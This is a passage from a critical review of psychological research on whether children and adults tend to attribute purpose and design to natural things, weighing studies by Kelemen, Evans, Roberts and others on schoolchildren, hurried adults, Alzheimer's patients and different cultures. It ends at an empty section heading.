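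The younger children's preference is therefore hard to attribute to chance, but it is doubtful that the fourth graders preferred purposes overall. Kelemen writes that children in all three grades preferred purposes for things like rocks, but the oldest group's 57% combines a clear preference for social purposes with a slight tendency to reject self-serving ones. Unlike adults, the ten-year-olds hadn't yet ruled purposes out.

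The kind of purpose children preferred for nonliving things changed with age in the first experiment, but it made no reliable difference in the second, so the age pattern may be weak evidence of a real change. In the first experiment, first graders clearly favoured only self-serving purposes, second graders accepted either kind, and fourth graders preferred purposes that benefit others, which is how people think about artifacts. Kelemen suggests that the change reflects a growing understanding of biology, perhaps helped by popular ideas about ecology.

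The first graders chose purposes for animals' body parts only 53% of the time, less often than for rocks and ponds, which neither Keil nor Kelemen would have predicted. When other first graders answered the same questions in the second experiment, they chose the self-serving purposes 75% of the time and the social ones 84% of the time. Kelemen treats the 53% figure as an anomaly. She is probably right, but such a large difference also shows how unstable percentages from sixteen children can be.

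Kelemen worried that children might have treated the first experiment as make-believe and chosen answers, such as a rock protecting itself, because they made better stories. In the second experiment, the experimenter therefore began by explaining, with pictures and without reference to purpose, how scientists think clouds form. The sun warms the water in a lake, some of it turns into bubbles too small to see, these rise and cool back into drops, and many drops together make a cloud. The experimenter then asked the child to "try and think like a scientist" and went on to the questions about animals, rocks and ponds.

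First and second graders still chose purposes about seven times in ten. Only the fourth graders' rate seemed to fall, from 57% to 44%. Kelemen counts this as a shift because the group no longer had a significant preference for any kind of purpose. But when she compared the two experiments directly, she found no significant effect of the lesson at any age. The fourth graders may have learned something from the lesson, or the two groups of fourth graders may have differed by chance.

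The result is fairly good evidence that the children were not playing, but weaker evidence of how firmly they hold on to purposes. The lesson explained clouds, and none of the questions afterwards were about clouds. To apply it, the children would have had to infer that if clouds have a purely physical cause, rocks, ponds and sand probably do too. That is a difficult inference for a seven-year-old after a few minutes of teaching. A lesson on how rocks become pointy might have worked much better.

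### Does a purpose need a designer?

All of this concerns the purpose claim. The experimenter never mentioned a maker, and a child could pick "so that animals could scratch on them" without thinking about who had arranged it. Kelemen offers a weaker and a stronger interpretation. In the weaker one, children who lack an explanation may only be borrowing one from artifacts, whose presence people usually explain by their use. In the stronger one, children may really regard nature as made for something, so that a river too dirty for animals to drink from is broken in the way a refrigerator can be broken. Only the stronger interpretation involves the design claim.

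Kelemen and DiYanni conducted the London interviews to find out which is right. Before offering any answers to choose from, they asked the children why the first ever monkey or river existed, or why the first ever flood occurred. For animals and natural objects, the children gave purposes more often than any other kind of answer. One child thought the earth had needed mountains as a sort of paperweight, because of all the earthquakes. Another said a zoo manager had wanted monkeys and there weren't any, so God had to create them.

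Of the 119 purposes that children gave for animals, rivers and mountains, only ten served the thing itself. The rest were mostly like the purposes of artifacts, as if the thing were meant to benefit someone else. For storms and floods, though, the children mostly gave physical causes, such as two clouds bashing together. When they later had to choose between a purpose and a physical cause for these events, they chose the physical cause 70% of the time. Because storms, unlike mountains, come with a visible sequence of causes, this difference fits the idea that children turn to purposes when they have no mechanism to offer.

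The correlation of about .3 between purposes and designers held both for the purposes children volunteered and for the ones they chose from a pair of answers. Older children tended to give fewer of both, which inflates the correlations. Controlling for age reduced them to .27 and .24, which are significant only on a one-tailed test. With 55 children, a result of .30 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from almost zero to about .5. Children who mentioned a maker unprompted did not give more purposes than the others (the correlations were −.02 and .13), although, as with the boat, children may have thought of a maker without mentioning one.

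The order of the questions makes the link harder to interpret. Every child answered the question about designers last, so that it wouldn't influence the answers about purpose. But a child who had just said that the first bird existed to eat worms might then conclude that somebody made it for that purpose. Kelemen and DiYanni think this unlikely, because children rarely care about being consistent and couldn't have known which question was coming. The second reason is weak, because children can base an answer on what they have already said without having foreseen the question.

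If some children first inferred a designer during the interview, they had no settled belief in one beforehand but needed only one question to get from a purpose to a maker. That easy step would matter about as much as an existing belief in judging whether inferring a designer takes little effort.

Evans (2001), in *Cognitive and contextual factors in the emergence of diverse belief systems*, asked about origins rather than purposes. The participants were 185 children and 92 mothers from Christian fundamentalist and nonfundamentalist school communities, matched by age, education and locality. A typical question was how the very first sun bear got here on earth. Children answered in their own words and rated several suggestions: that God made it, that a person made it, that it changed from a different kind of animal, or that it just appeared.

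Children of eight to ten favoured creation in both communities. The abstract describes them as "exclusively creationist", which fits their ratings of suggested answers better than the answers they gave freely. Kelemen and DiYanni report creationist answers at 94% to 98% for the ratings, but 67% to 73% for the free answers. By early adolescence, the children shared the dominant beliefs of their community, as their mothers did. But whatever their parents believed, children who knew more natural history were more likely to accept evolution, and those more interested in religion were more likely to accept creation.

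The youngest group is the most informative about whether children assume a designer by default. Among five- to seven-year-olds, those in fundamentalist schools endorsed creation, but the others, answering freely, were as likely to say that the animal had just appeared as that God had made it. This is evidence against an effortless default, because the preference for a maker was less consistent at six than at nine. When creation was suggested to the same young children, about nine in ten accepted it, even though many hadn't thought of a designer themselves.

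### Inventing a designer or accepting one

Kelemen draws these findings together by asking whether children are "intuitive theists", meaning that they are disposed to see natural things as artifacts designed by a nonhuman agent. The term doesn't imply that they have religious feelings or a considered belief in God. To be intuitive theists, children would need to keep in mind an agent they can't see, credit it with a mind unlike a person's, and understand that an object's purpose can come from its designer.

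Imaginary companions suggest that children can think about an unseen agent by three or four. Some of these companions live on stars or can hear wishes, and children keep track of their opinions for long periods. To study how children think about unusual minds, Justin Barrett and colleagues showed them a cracker box that turned out to contain pebbles, then asked what someone who hadn't looked inside would think was in it. Three-year-olds said pebbles, as if everybody knew what they knew. Many four- and five-year-olds realised that a person would expect crackers, but said God would know about the pebbles. The children came from Protestant homes, though Yukatec Maya children have given similar answers.

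Psychologists disagree about when children connect purpose with a designer. Kelemen puts it at four or five, based on experiments like the one with Jane's bad back. Adee Matan and Susan Carey told children about objects that one person had made for one purpose, such as watering flowers, but another person used for something else, such as making tea. Four-year-olds tended to go by the maker's intention, but on some trials the order of the options swayed them. Matan and Carey concluded that the maker's intention does not organise children's thinking about artifacts until about six. Tim German and Margaret Defeyter found that five-year-olds readily see that a box can serve as a platform, whereas six- and seven-year-olds are slower because they think of a box as a container. This also suggests that an object's original purpose starts to dominate children's thinking fairly late.

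Kelemen disputes the later dates, partly because adults in one of German's other tasks often ignored the designer too. The dates matter because four-year-olds already say that mountains and clouds are made for something. If children that age don't yet think of purposes as coming from designers, they are attributing purpose without inferring design, and the preschool experiments provide no evidence about designers.

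Even if five- or six-year-olds do have all the requirements, there are two ways to understand their answers about God. On the stronger reading, which Kelemen favours, children are predisposed to explain nature by somebody's intentions and would do so unaided. On the milder reading, they are good at detecting agents and thinking about minds, which makes them receptive to the designer adults tell them about, but they would not come up with one on their own.

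If children invent designers, they should do so even when their elders never mention a creator. If they only accept designers they hear about, children who never hear of one might still give purposes to rocks and rivers but should not credit those purposes to a maker. Such children are hard to find, since most cultures have a creation myth, as Evans notes in a later chapter. Britain is less religious than the United States, but the London interviews are still a weak test, because school records listed a religion for about three-quarters of the children.

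It would be better to study children in a society that believes in spirits but not in a creator. If a child there said that someone had made the mountains, imitation couldn't easily explain it, because the adults don't believe that. In 1932 the anthropologist Margaret Mead reported that Manus children, in a small animist society, tended not to give supernatural explanations. At face value, this supports the milder reading. But Kelemen finds the data hard to interpret, because Mead was studying whether children think objects are conscious, and relied on measures such as drawings and questions about whether objects meant harm.

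Children nearly always call the designer God, but this is weak evidence about where the idea comes from, because a child who had independently arrived at the idea of an unnamed designer would soon learn the name other people use. It would be more useful to know whether children have the idea before they are taught it, and on that point the nonfundamentalist five- to seven-year-olds fit the milder reading better. Evans takes a position in between, in which children generate intuitive ideas about origins, both natural and intentional, and their community encourages some and discourages others.

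So far, the case that children readily give purposes to nature is considerably stronger than the case that they come up with a designer themselves. If they do only the first, a readiness to see purposes would not be enough to make a learner that had never heard of designers think of one.

If Kelemen's stronger reading is right, and the tendency comes from how human minds work rather than from childish ignorance, education should add other explanations without removing the tendency. Adults who know how rocks form should still be drawn to purpose-based explanations when they have no time to think, and adults who never learned the scientific explanation should answer much as the children did.

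## Adults under time pressure, in illness and without schooling

Piaget thought children outgrow the idea that nature exists for a purpose. Casler and Kelemen (2008), in *Developmental Continuity in Teleo-Functional Explanation*, argue that people never lose this idea and that physical explanations only suppress it. If so, the idea should return in adults whenever suppression fails.

Psychologists have looked for overattribution of purpose in adults with little schooling, in people with Alzheimer's disease, and in healthy, educated adults given only a few seconds to answer. A hurried physicist still knows how rocks form, but a person with dementia may have forgotten, and someone who never studied science may never have known. People without a physical explanation may accept a purpose just because they know of no alternative. Only the experiments on hurried adults directly test whether people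 normally suppress a tendency to see purpose, so the argument that this tendency is a lifelong default depends heavily on those experiments.

### Romani adults with and without schooling

Casler and Kelemen interviewed 35 Romani adults from one community in central Romania. Sixteen had averaged less than six years of school, and twelve of these reported no science teaching. The other nineteen had averaged nearly twelve years, with at least four years of science. Everyone answered Kelemen's questions about extinct animals, rocks and ponds, but nobody was given the lesson on clouds.

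For nonliving things, the less schooled adults chose the purpose 58% of the time and the more schooled adults 16%, close to the 11% for American undergraduates. People with more years of schooling chose fewer scientifically unwarranted purposes (r = −.59). Age did not predict their choices once the analysis included schooling, so growing up does not seem to be enough by itself to make people reject such purposes.

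The evidence that the less schooled adults preferred purposes is less clear, because 58% is not significantly above chance. Only five of the sixteen chose the purpose at least three times out of four, about as many as guessing would produce. In Kelemen's first experiment, eleven of the sixteen first graders did so.

Casler and Kelemen doubt that these adults were guessing, because adults with more schooling chose fewer purposes, and random answers would not produce that pattern. But the correlation includes both groups, and it would also appear if the less schooled adults guessed while the more schooled ones rejected purposes. Casler and Kelemen also argue, more convincingly, that adults who had come to see nature in physical terms would recognise a physical answer as the right sort, even if they didn't know the details. This counts against the idea that everyone outgrows purposes with age.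 But if people explained nature by purpose by default, these adults should have favoured purposes, and they showed almost no preference.

There is also some doubt about whether schooling caused the difference. Nobody assigned people to attend school or not, and those who attended may have differed from the others in other ways. The more schooled adults also read the questions in a booklet, while the others heard them and answered aloud.

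### When illness damages what people know

In 2007 Tania Lombrozo, Deborah Kelemen and Deborah Zaitchik reported a test of people with Alzheimer's disease. Lombrozo expected dementia to weaken the causal beliefs that normally limit explanations based on purpose, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Inside the Mind of a Creationist*. The patients had been to school, so they presumably once held such beliefs. The researchers gave them questions suitable for children and compared their answers with those of healthy young and elderly adults. Unlike both comparison groups, the patients accepted purpose-based explanations for a wide range of natural phenomena and preferred them to physical ones.

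This is better evidence of a preference than the Romani study, because the patients systematically favoured purposes. But Alzheimer's disease also affects other beliefs that could make a purpose seem reasonable. In *Animist thinking in the elderly and in patients with Alzheimer's disease*, Zaitchik and Solomon found that most patients attributed life to inanimate things that seem to act by themselves, such as the sun and fire, and half attributed it to things like cars and lamps. Someone who thinks the sun is alive could easily conclude that it shines for a reason, without any general tendency to see purposes.

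Many of the healthy elderly people in that study also said that the sun or fire was alive. This is consistent with childhood ideas surviving into old age, but it also shows that belief in purposes is not the only childlike idea to appear in later life. And because the disease damages knowledge itself, it is unclear from the patients' answers whether they could no longer suppress a belief in purposes or adopted one because they had forgotten the alternative.

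### Judging explanations in a few seconds

In experiments published in 2009, Deborah Kelemen and Evelyn Rosset asked undergraduates to judge whether statements shown on a screen were good or bad explanations. Some students saw each statement for 3.2 seconds, others for 5 seconds, and a third group had no time limit. The hurried students accepted more scientifically unfounded explanations based on purpose, but they did not make more mistakes on the control statements.

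In experiments of this kind, the control statements show whether people can still read and judge properly at speed. Some are plainly true, such as that doctors prescribe antibiotics in order to treat infections, and others are plainly false, such as that people smoke cigarettes in order to get lung cancer. If hurried people still get these right but start accepting purposes for natural things, time pressure seems to have exposed something they would normally suppress. However, the students in 2009 ticked their answers on a sheet, so they could go on thinking after a statement had disappeared, which may partly explain why they did so well on the controls.

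Kelemen, Rottman and Seston (2013), in *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies*, gave the task to physical scientists at top-ranked American universities, who should have had the strongest reasons to reject purposes in nature. They compared the scientists with undergraduates and with other adults of similar age to the scientists. The scientists accepted fewer unwarranted purposes overall than either group, but they too accepted more when hurried. Time pressure changed accuracy by 14 percentage points on the unwarranted purposes and by 3 points on the control items.

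Kelemen, Rottman and Seston then tested humanities scholars, who accepted about as many purpose-based explanations as the scientists did. The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, takes this to mean that further education of any kind masks belief in purposes, though only up to a point. If learning physics or geology replaced purpose-based explanations with mechanistic ones, scientists would probably do better than humanities scholars. But long education may also make people read more carefully, or careful readers may stay in education longer. Either would help both groups on this test.

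Other researchers have repeated the basic result, including Rottman and colleagues (2017), who tested adults in China. The fifth study in Liquin and Lombrozo's 2018 paper is an exception. It is still fairly safe to say that hurried adults generally accept more purpose-based explanations, but what their acceptance reveals is much less certain.

### What the control statements can exclude

A hurried person who accepts that the Earth has a moon in order to control the tides may be expressing a belief that they usually suppress. Or they may have recognised that the moon affects the tides, found the statement plausible, and run out of time to examine the words "in order to". Roberts, Handley and Polito (2022) point out in *Does speeded decision-making reveal tacit teleological tendencies?* that the usual comparison does not distinguish between these explanations, because it combines true and false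 controls. If time pressure just makes people accept more false statements, their accuracy on true controls could hide that increase.

Roberts and colleagues therefore ran two preregistered studies with the controls separated. They recruited 273 English speakers online for the first, none with more than an undergraduate degree, and 250 Australian psychology students for the second. Participants judged 98 statements as true or false, either at their own pace or within 3.2 seconds. The false controls included false purposes, such as the claim that houses have doorbells to make dogs bark, and false physical explanations, such as the claim that pebbles have rounded edges because they are little.

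The table shows how often people accepted each kind of statement. The last column gives the effect of time pressure on accuracy in standard deviations, a measure of how much people differed from one another.

| | At their own pace | Within 3.2 seconds | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online sample: purposes for natural things | 38% | 55% | 0.79 |
| Online sample: false controls | 5% | 14% | 1.03 |
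| Online sample: true controls | 95% | 90% | 0.78 |
| Students: purposes for natural things | 39% | 60% | 0.96 |
| Students: false controls | 5% | 15% | 1.48 |
| Students: true controls | 91% | 89% | 0.32 |

Time pressure raised acceptance of purposes by more percentage points than acceptance of false controls. But in standard deviations it affected the false controls more, because nearly everyone rejects those when they have time, so even a small change is large by that measure. Roberts and colleagues conclude that hurried people become more willing to accept false statements in general and that the task does not reveal hidden beliefs about purpose.

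Their conclusion depends on which scale is appropriate, and neither obviously is. Blind guessing by hurried people would not be enough to produce these averages. For acceptance of the false controls to rise from 5% to 14% in the online sample, they would have to guess on about one statement in five. That much guessing would raise acceptance of the purposes only from 38% to about 40%, well short of the 55% observed.

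Suppose that people judge how plausible each statement sounds and accept less plausible ones when hurried. Slightly lower standards would then change their answers to many borderline statements but few ridiculous ones. Comparing odds (the chance of accepting a statement divided by the chance of rejecting it) is a convenient way to allow for this. Time pressure roughly tripled the odds of accepting a false control, from 0.05 to 0.16, but only doubled the odds of accepting a purpose, from about 0.6 to 1.2. If it had tripled those too, people would have accepted about 65% of the purposes.

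That model can explain the results without any special readiness to see purposes. It assumes that time pressure multiplies the odds by the same factor for every kind of statement, which may not be true. Still, it shows that a larger rise in percentage points is not enough to establish that people see purposes by default.

The model also doesn't explain why people with plenty of time accept 38% of the purposes but only 5% of the false controls. A default that people only partly suppress would explain it, but so would ordinary ignorance. Many people have never wondered why the Earth has a moon, whereas everyone knows what a doorbell is for. Because doorbells do make dogs bark, people's rejection of the doorbell statement rules out one simple alternative, that they accept any purpose that mentions a real effect. But people can reject that statement because they already know a better answer.

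A fairer control would use false physical explanations that people accept about 38% of the time when they aren't hurried. If time pressure raised acceptance of these explanations and of purposes equally, there would be little reason to think purposes are special. The case for a default would be much stronger than it is now if time pressure raised acceptance of purposes more.

### Does rejecting a purpose take effort?

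If people think of a purpose first and then suppress it, rejecting a purpose should take longer than accepting one. Roberts and colleagues tested this in participants who had no time limit. In the online sample, people took an average of 4.46 seconds to reject a purpose and 4.35 seconds to accept one, a difference that was not significant. It was still not significant when they considered only statements that 40% to 60% of people judged correctly, and the student sample gave the same result.

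These times are a problem for the simplest version of the default theory, but they may not refute it. Some people may accept a purpose only after looking for an objection and failing to find one, which would make acceptance slow too. Roberts and colleagues suggest instead that educated adults may think of a purpose and a physical explanation together, both without effort. Purpose-based explanations could then persist throughout life without being what people think of first.

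Another comparison uses the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures how readily people override a tempting answer. A typical question is "Emily's father has three daughters, and the first two are called April and May. What is the third called?" Many people think of June before they notice that the answer is Emily. In the online sample, higher scorers on a seven-question version accepted fewer purposes (r = −.41). They were also better at rejecting the false controls, and that correlation was just as strong (r = .41), so the first correlation may not be evidence of suppression. Among the students, the two correlations were −.22 and .27.

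People who reflect more may be better at spotting false statements of any kind. In both samples, participants who accepted more purpose-based explanations also tended to accept more false control statements, with correlations of about .6. Some of that overlap must come from combining hurried and unhurried participants, and some from inattentive ones. Even so, it is hard to claim that the test specifically measures how well people suppress purpose-based explanations.

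Earlier experiments may have underestimated the effect of time pressure because of their rules for excluding participants. Roberts and colleagues followed these studies in dropping anyone who got fewer than 80% of the controls right or, in the hurried group, answered fewer than 75% of the purpose statements in time. Among the students, this removed 76 of the 125 hurried participants but 6 of the 125 others. The excluded students had scored lower on the reflection test, and lower scorers tend to accept more purposes. Removing them therefore makes the hurried group look more sceptical than it should.

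### A warning that lowered acceptance

Davenport and Coley (2025), in *Means to an end*, tried to make people think more in terms of purposes but accidentally made them do so less. They tested this on 157 students, out of 291 participants across two studies. Some of the students read a short text on teleological explanation and when it is and isn't appropriate, then made up purposes for things such as candle wicks and the husks on ears of corn. The others read an unrelated passage of similar length and difficulty.

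All the students then judged nine unwarranted purposes mixed with true and false controls. Some had two seconds to respond and accepted an average of 5.86 of the nine. The others had to wait ten seconds before responding and accepted 4.52. Students who had read about teleological explanation accepted 4.66, compared with 5.55 for those who had read the other passage. Davenport and Coley think the passage on teleological explanation worked as a refutation, alerting students to a mistake they might otherwise have made.

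The warning's effect on the number of purposes accepted did not differ reliably between hurried and unhurried students. If rejecting a purpose requires reflection, the warning should have helped mainly the unhurried students. It may therefore have changed quick judgments too, although a study of this size could easily miss a moderate difference. The article also does not report how many of the false controls students accepted, so we cannot tell whether the warning made them more sceptical of purposes or of everything.

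The students who waited ten seconds still accepted half of the unwarranted purposes. For many of these statements, then, they were not suppressing a belief that time pressure could reveal, because they already expressed it without that pressure.

### From purposes to designers

These experiments test only the purpose claim. In 2015 Elisa Järnefelt, Caitlin Canfield and Deborah Kelemen tested the design claim more directly in *The divided mind of a disbeliever*. In three online studies, they asked nonreligious adults in the United States and Finland whether "some being" had purposefully made the natural things in a series of pictures. People said yes more often when they had to answer quickly, although they still did well on the control pictures.

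This is the closest that research on adults comes to showing that people infer a designer by default. The question mentions a maker, and the participants had no religious belief that would explain a yes. Some did think of nature itself as a kind of agent, and they were more likely to say that some being had made things, but the tendency remained after the researchers controlled for these beliefs.

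As with the controls in the speeded purpose studies, good performance on the easy control pictures shows that people could still do the task, but not that they would resist other tempting false answers. And because the question mentions a maker, a yes doesn't show that these adults would think of a designer unprompted. The same limit applies to the children who accepted creation when it was suggested.

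Casler and Kelemen describe adults' tendency to see purposes in nature as a side effect of a social mind biased towards explaining things by intentions. In support, they cite Rosset's work on how people interpret human actions. In experiments published in 2008, Rosset gave people sentences such as "He set the house on fire", which could describe either an accident or a deliberate act. People who had to answer quickly judged the actions intentional more often. In 2012, Jamie Hughes, Joshua Sandry and David Trafimow reported evidence against such a bias.

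The bias, if real, concerns people's actions, most of which are deliberate. Guessing that an action was deliberate is therefore sensible when there is no time to think. To conclude that someone made the mountains, people would have to extend that guess to things they saw no one make.

If they do, people who see intentions everywhere should also accept more purposes in nature. Roberts and colleagues tested this with a questionnaire about anthropomorphism, the habit of treating things as if they had human minds. One item, for example, was about whether people sometimes feel that the sea can be angry. Higher scorers did accept more purposes, as a 2021 study by Roberts and others had also found, but the correlations were only .18 and .19. Belief in God correlated with accepting purposes to a similar degree in the online sample (.21), but not reliably among the students (.08). People who scored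 higher on either measure also tended to accept more false controls, so even these weak correlations may not be specific to purposes.

Davenport and Coley's results are stronger evidence against the idea that purposes come from reading intentions into events. They expected people who accept many purposes to treat the outcome of an action as if the person had intended it. They tested this with stories in which intentions and outcomes didn't match. In one, a woman puts white powder in her friend's coffee, thinking it is sugar, but it is poison and the friend dies.

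In the first study, accepting purposes was unrelated both to judging people by outcomes and to skill at working out what others believe (r = .08). In the second, with 134 adults and no time pressure, those who accepted more purposes judged accidental harm somewhat less permissible (r = −.25) but were no more inclined to punish it. Yet many participants who judged people by outcomes had correctly said what the person intended, so a general habit of seeing intentions behind outcomes cannot explain their judgments.

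## Rival explanations of the findings

Most of the evidence for overattribution consists of answers to questions. An experimenter asks why a rock is pointy, a child picks a purpose, and a psychologist infers how the child sees nature. Other psychologists accept the answers but explain them differently. The children may have misunderstood what the experimenter wanted to know, described how things in nature depend on one another, or repeated what adults had told them. Or they may have acquired a preference for purposes through ordinary learning, including learning that goes wrong. Several of these explanations could be true at once, and they don't all conflict with the same part of Kelemen's hypothesis.

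### What "why" asks for

"Why do trees have leaves?" can be a question about how leaves grow or about what they do for the tree. In *Implicit questions shape information preferences*, Joo, Yousif and Keil tested whether people decide which meaning is intended before they judge any answer. They showed 100 American adults Kelemen's questions about extinct animals and rocks, added some about artifacts, and asked what the questioner really wanted to know. Adults took the question to be about purpose 86% of the time for animals and 95% for artifacts. For things like rocks and ponds, they took it to be about how the thing got that way 87% of the time. Another 100 adults showed the same pattern when they chose which question they would rather have answered.

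Adults' preferences for purposes or physical causes follow the same division. Adults may therefore reject the explanation about itchy animals, and children may accept it, because they understand the question differently. Joo and colleagues add that knowing what something is for is often more useful than knowing how it works. A child who sees a microwave for the first time, for example, gains more from learning its purpose than its mechanism.

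In later experiments with 880 people, reported in *Understanding "Why"*, Joo, Yousif and Keil (2022) found that people endorse a purpose if it answers the question they think they heard, even when the answer is explicitly not a cause. The researchers conclude that people can endorse an answer about purpose without accepting the purpose as an explanation.

People distinguish what an object is for from why it is the way it is when a story makes the two differ. Joo, Yousif and Knobe, in *Teleology beyond explanation*, told 800 adults about objects such as metal tubes that were made as drinking straws but that everyone in the town later agreed to use only as wind chimes. Some participants rated, from 0 to 7, whether the tubes are the way they are so that they can make music. Across this and similar stories, the new purpose averaged 3.09 and the original one 4.92. Others rated whether the tubes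 are for making music, and the new purpose averaged slightly higher than the original, at 4.36 to 3.88. Children may think similarly. In an experiment by Siegel and Callanan that the same paper describes, five-year-olds heard that someone had made an object to trap bugs but that many people now collected raindrops with it. They tended to say it was for collecting raindrops.

So when a preschooler told King Puppet that a mountain was for climbing, the child may have been reporting a use. But the wording account has more trouble with the older children and the pointy rock. The two papers on "why" questions tested adults, and adults hear "Why are the rocks so pointy?" as a question about how. To explain the seven-year-olds, we have to suppose that they hear "What is the point for?", and it would be odd to hear that question about a rock without already thinking that the point might be for something.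 In that case the overattribution has only moved from the answer to the question. (A child might instead reason that an adult who offers a purpose as one of two answers must have purposes in mind, which would be good sense and no error about rocks.)

Some of Kelemen's evidence also doesn't depend on the word "why". Preschoolers heard two characters disagree about whether a cloud is made for something or can merely do things, and they mostly sided with the one who said it is made for something.

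The questions children ask without prompting would be useful evidence. Lombrozo, Bonawitz and Scalise (2018), in *Young children's learning and generalization of teleological and mechanistic explanations*, cite a 2006 study by Greif and others in which children sometimes asked what an artifact was for but never asked this about an animal. That supports Keil's selective teleology, at least for whole animals, on which he and Kelemen disagree sharply.

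The questions children ask at home reveal less than one would hope about whether they are looking for causes or purposes. Kelemen, Callanan and colleagues, in *Why Things Happen* (2005), collected 590 questions that children of three to five had asked their parents. Of the 431 that called for an explanation, only seven were unmistakably about what something was for, such as one child's question about what stars are for. But 87% could have been about either a cause or a purpose, which is the same ambiguity that troubles the experiments. The children rarely asked a plain "what for?" question even about artifacts, which everyone agrees they regard as having purposes, so their failure to ask it about rocks is little evidence that they think rocks have no purpose.

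The wording account therefore weakens the evidence for the purpose claim, mainly where the experimenter asked what something was for. It doesn't affect the goal claim, since the infants who watched circles answered no questions. It also doesn't explain away answers about designers, because the question "Did someone make the first river, or did it just happen?" isn't ambiguous between a cause and a use.

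### Purposes as relations between living things

A child who says that clouds are for raining could be making a sound observation. *Teleological reasoning about nature* (ojalehto, Waxman and Medin, 2013) argues that such statements may express how things depend on one another, from the point of view of whoever benefits. Animals need rain, so from their point of view, clouds are for raining. The paper calls this a relational-deictic account ("deictic" means that the statement depends on a point of view, as "here" depends on where the speaker is).

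This explanation starts from two paradoxes in promiscuous teleology. The first is that infants readily tell living things from artifacts, and young children reason well about animals and plants, yet schoolchildren supposedly treat a bird as a kind of tool. The second is that if people need Western science education to stop seeing purposes in nature, Indigenous adults without it should be confused about the natural world, yet many of them know far more ecology than Western-educated adults. The Itza' Maya of Guatemala point out that animals help plants by spreading their seeds, and Menominee people in the United States point out that porcupines may kill trees by stripping the bark but also let light reach the forest floor.

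The paradoxes disappear if purposes describe relations, such as the one between jays and pines in the California mountains. If asked whether pines grow there because they are homes for birds, someone trained to consider each thing separately will say no, because pines grow from seeds. Someone who considers the pair may say yes, because the birds nest in the pines, eat the insects that harm them and scatter their seeds. The second answer includes more about ecology than the first, and it is partly causal, since pines do badly where the birds have gone.

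This account predicts that people will give one thing several purposes, depending on whose point of view they take, and that they can do so without believing in a designer. Preschoolers in an earlier study by Kelemen and others gave varied reasons why birds go up in trees, such as to build a nest, to eat insects, or because they love living there. Stronger evidence comes from the patients with Alzheimer's disease, who accepted more purposes than healthy people of their age but were no more likely to invoke a creator. If seeing purposes meant seeing design, they should have invoked a creator more often too.

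Both paradoxes are less damaging to Kelemen's account than they first appear. She proposes that children know birds from tools but borrow the kind of explanation that suits artifacts when they have no other. A child can know that nobody built a rock and still think it is there for something. As for the cultural paradox, knowing how species interact doesn't explain why there are rocks. The main evidence that unschooled adults favour explanations by purpose also came from the Romani study, in which the less schooled group hardly favoured them, so there may be less of a paradox to resolve.

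The relational account has more trouble explaining why children saw purposes where there was no relation. Half of the purposes Kelemen offered for nonliving things were self-serving, such as a pond being still so that it would never spill, and first and second graders chose these about as often as the ones that served animals. To test whether the pictured animals were prompting children to choose purposes, Kelemen (2003), in *British and American children's preferences for teleo-functional explanations of the natural world*, removed them from the questions and answers about rocks, ponds and sand. The 23 American second graders who heard this version still chose purposes 74% of the time when the thing itself benefited and 70% when something else did.

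Jane's answer causes a similar difficulty. It is close to what ojalehto and colleagues think children mean, yet most preschoolers sided with Ben.

The relational account is probably right about some people, perhaps especially adults who think a lot about ecology. Lombrozo, Bonawitz and Scalise mention a 2016 comparison in which Quechua speakers in Peru gave more purposes involving ecological relationships than Americans did. Where the account is right, people do attribute purpose to nature but are not mistaken to do so, and their answers don't support the design claim. The account doesn't explain why London schoolchildren said that someone made the first bird, or why nonreligious adults in a hurry agreed that some being had made things in nature.

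### What children hear from adults

Children might explain nature by purpose because the people around them do. The early experiments all took place in the United States, which is unusually religious for a rich country. In the surveys Kelemen cites, 63% of Americans but 21% of British people said they knew without doubt that God exists. She therefore gave 48 children in West London the questions about rocks and ponds, with the lesson on clouds, and compared their answers with those of the American children who had done the same task.

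The British children chose purposes for nonliving things 59% of the time and the Americans 61%. Religion seems to have affected their beliefs about animals instead. At seven and eight, American children were much more willing than British children to believe that an animal has a big body so that smaller animals can shelter under it. Kelemen suspects that the Americans had heard more about a benevolent creation.

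The totals were nearly equal, but the countries differed somewhat at particular ages, although none of these differences was statistically reliable for nonliving things. British seven- and eight-year-olds chose purposes somewhat less often than American children of the same age and were not clearly above chance. British ten-year-olds chose them more often than American ten-year-olds, 56% of the time compared with 44%, which is the opposite of what we would expect if American religion sustained the preference. With 16 children of each age in each country, the comparison could still have missed a moderate effect.

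Mainland China makes for a stronger contrast because it is highly secular and lies outside the Jewish, Christian and Muslim traditions, in which a creator is central. In *Is the bias for function-based explanations culturally universal?* (2017), Schachner and colleagues tested children and adults there. The children endorsed purpose-based explanations for the features and origins of different kinds of natural things. They did so less in each higher grade, and the adults endorsed only purposes that science accepts.

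Culture affects how strongly people prefer explanations that give a purpose. By age six, secular Israeli children favour purposes less, and for fewer kinds of things, than orthodox children, according to a 2009 study that Lombrozo, Bonawitz and Scalise describe. When Kelemen asked college-educated adults to write down why things like thunderstorms occur, Americans gave a purpose 23% of the time and British people 12%. But the preference appears in London, Oakland and mainland China, so the religion of any one of these places can't be its source.

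Parents might teach children to explain things by their purpose, even without teaching religion. To find out, Kelemen, Callanan and colleagues telephoned 48 Mexican-descent families in California every two or three days for two weeks and asked what the children had wanted to know and how their parents had answered. When a question about nonliving nature could have been about either a cause or a purpose, parents gave a cause 60% of the time and a purpose 24%. Nine of the 21 parents who received such a question answered with a purpose at least once. Some of them had practical reasons. Three mentioned that their child asked why it gets dark when the child didn't want to stop playing or go to bed, and "because we have to sleep" is a useful answer in that situation.

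The mothers were relying on memory. They also knew that the study was about "why things happen" and "how things work", which may have made them more likely to notice, or to give, causal answers. As a check, the researchers used recordings that a father had made of his son Abe between the ages of three and five. Abe's parents also gave more causes than purposes. But in some 150 half-hour sessions, Abe asked only four questions about nonliving nature, and none of them got an explanation of either kind, so the recordings confirm very little about how parents explain things like rocks and rain.

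Even with those doubts, it is hard to see how children could get a preference for purposes by copying parents who mostly explain things by their causes. But they could have got it elsewhere. Lombrozo, Bonawitz and Scalise, for example, quote a picture book that tells readers the stars shine "all for you". Kelemen accepts that children may need only a little encouragement, but replies that we would then have to explain why so little is enough. This is a fair reply about purposes, because children hear at least as much encouragement to think in terms of causes.

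The British and Chinese comparisons are much weaker evidence against testimony when the question is about designers. Like the Californian one, they measured attributions of purpose, so they leave open whether children learn about a maker from other people. The London children who named a designer mostly named God, and the youngest children outside fundamentalist schools in Evans's study did not favour creation unless someone suggested it. Testimony does not overturn the claim about purpose, but it remains a serious rival explanation for the findings about design.

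### Learning from a few examples

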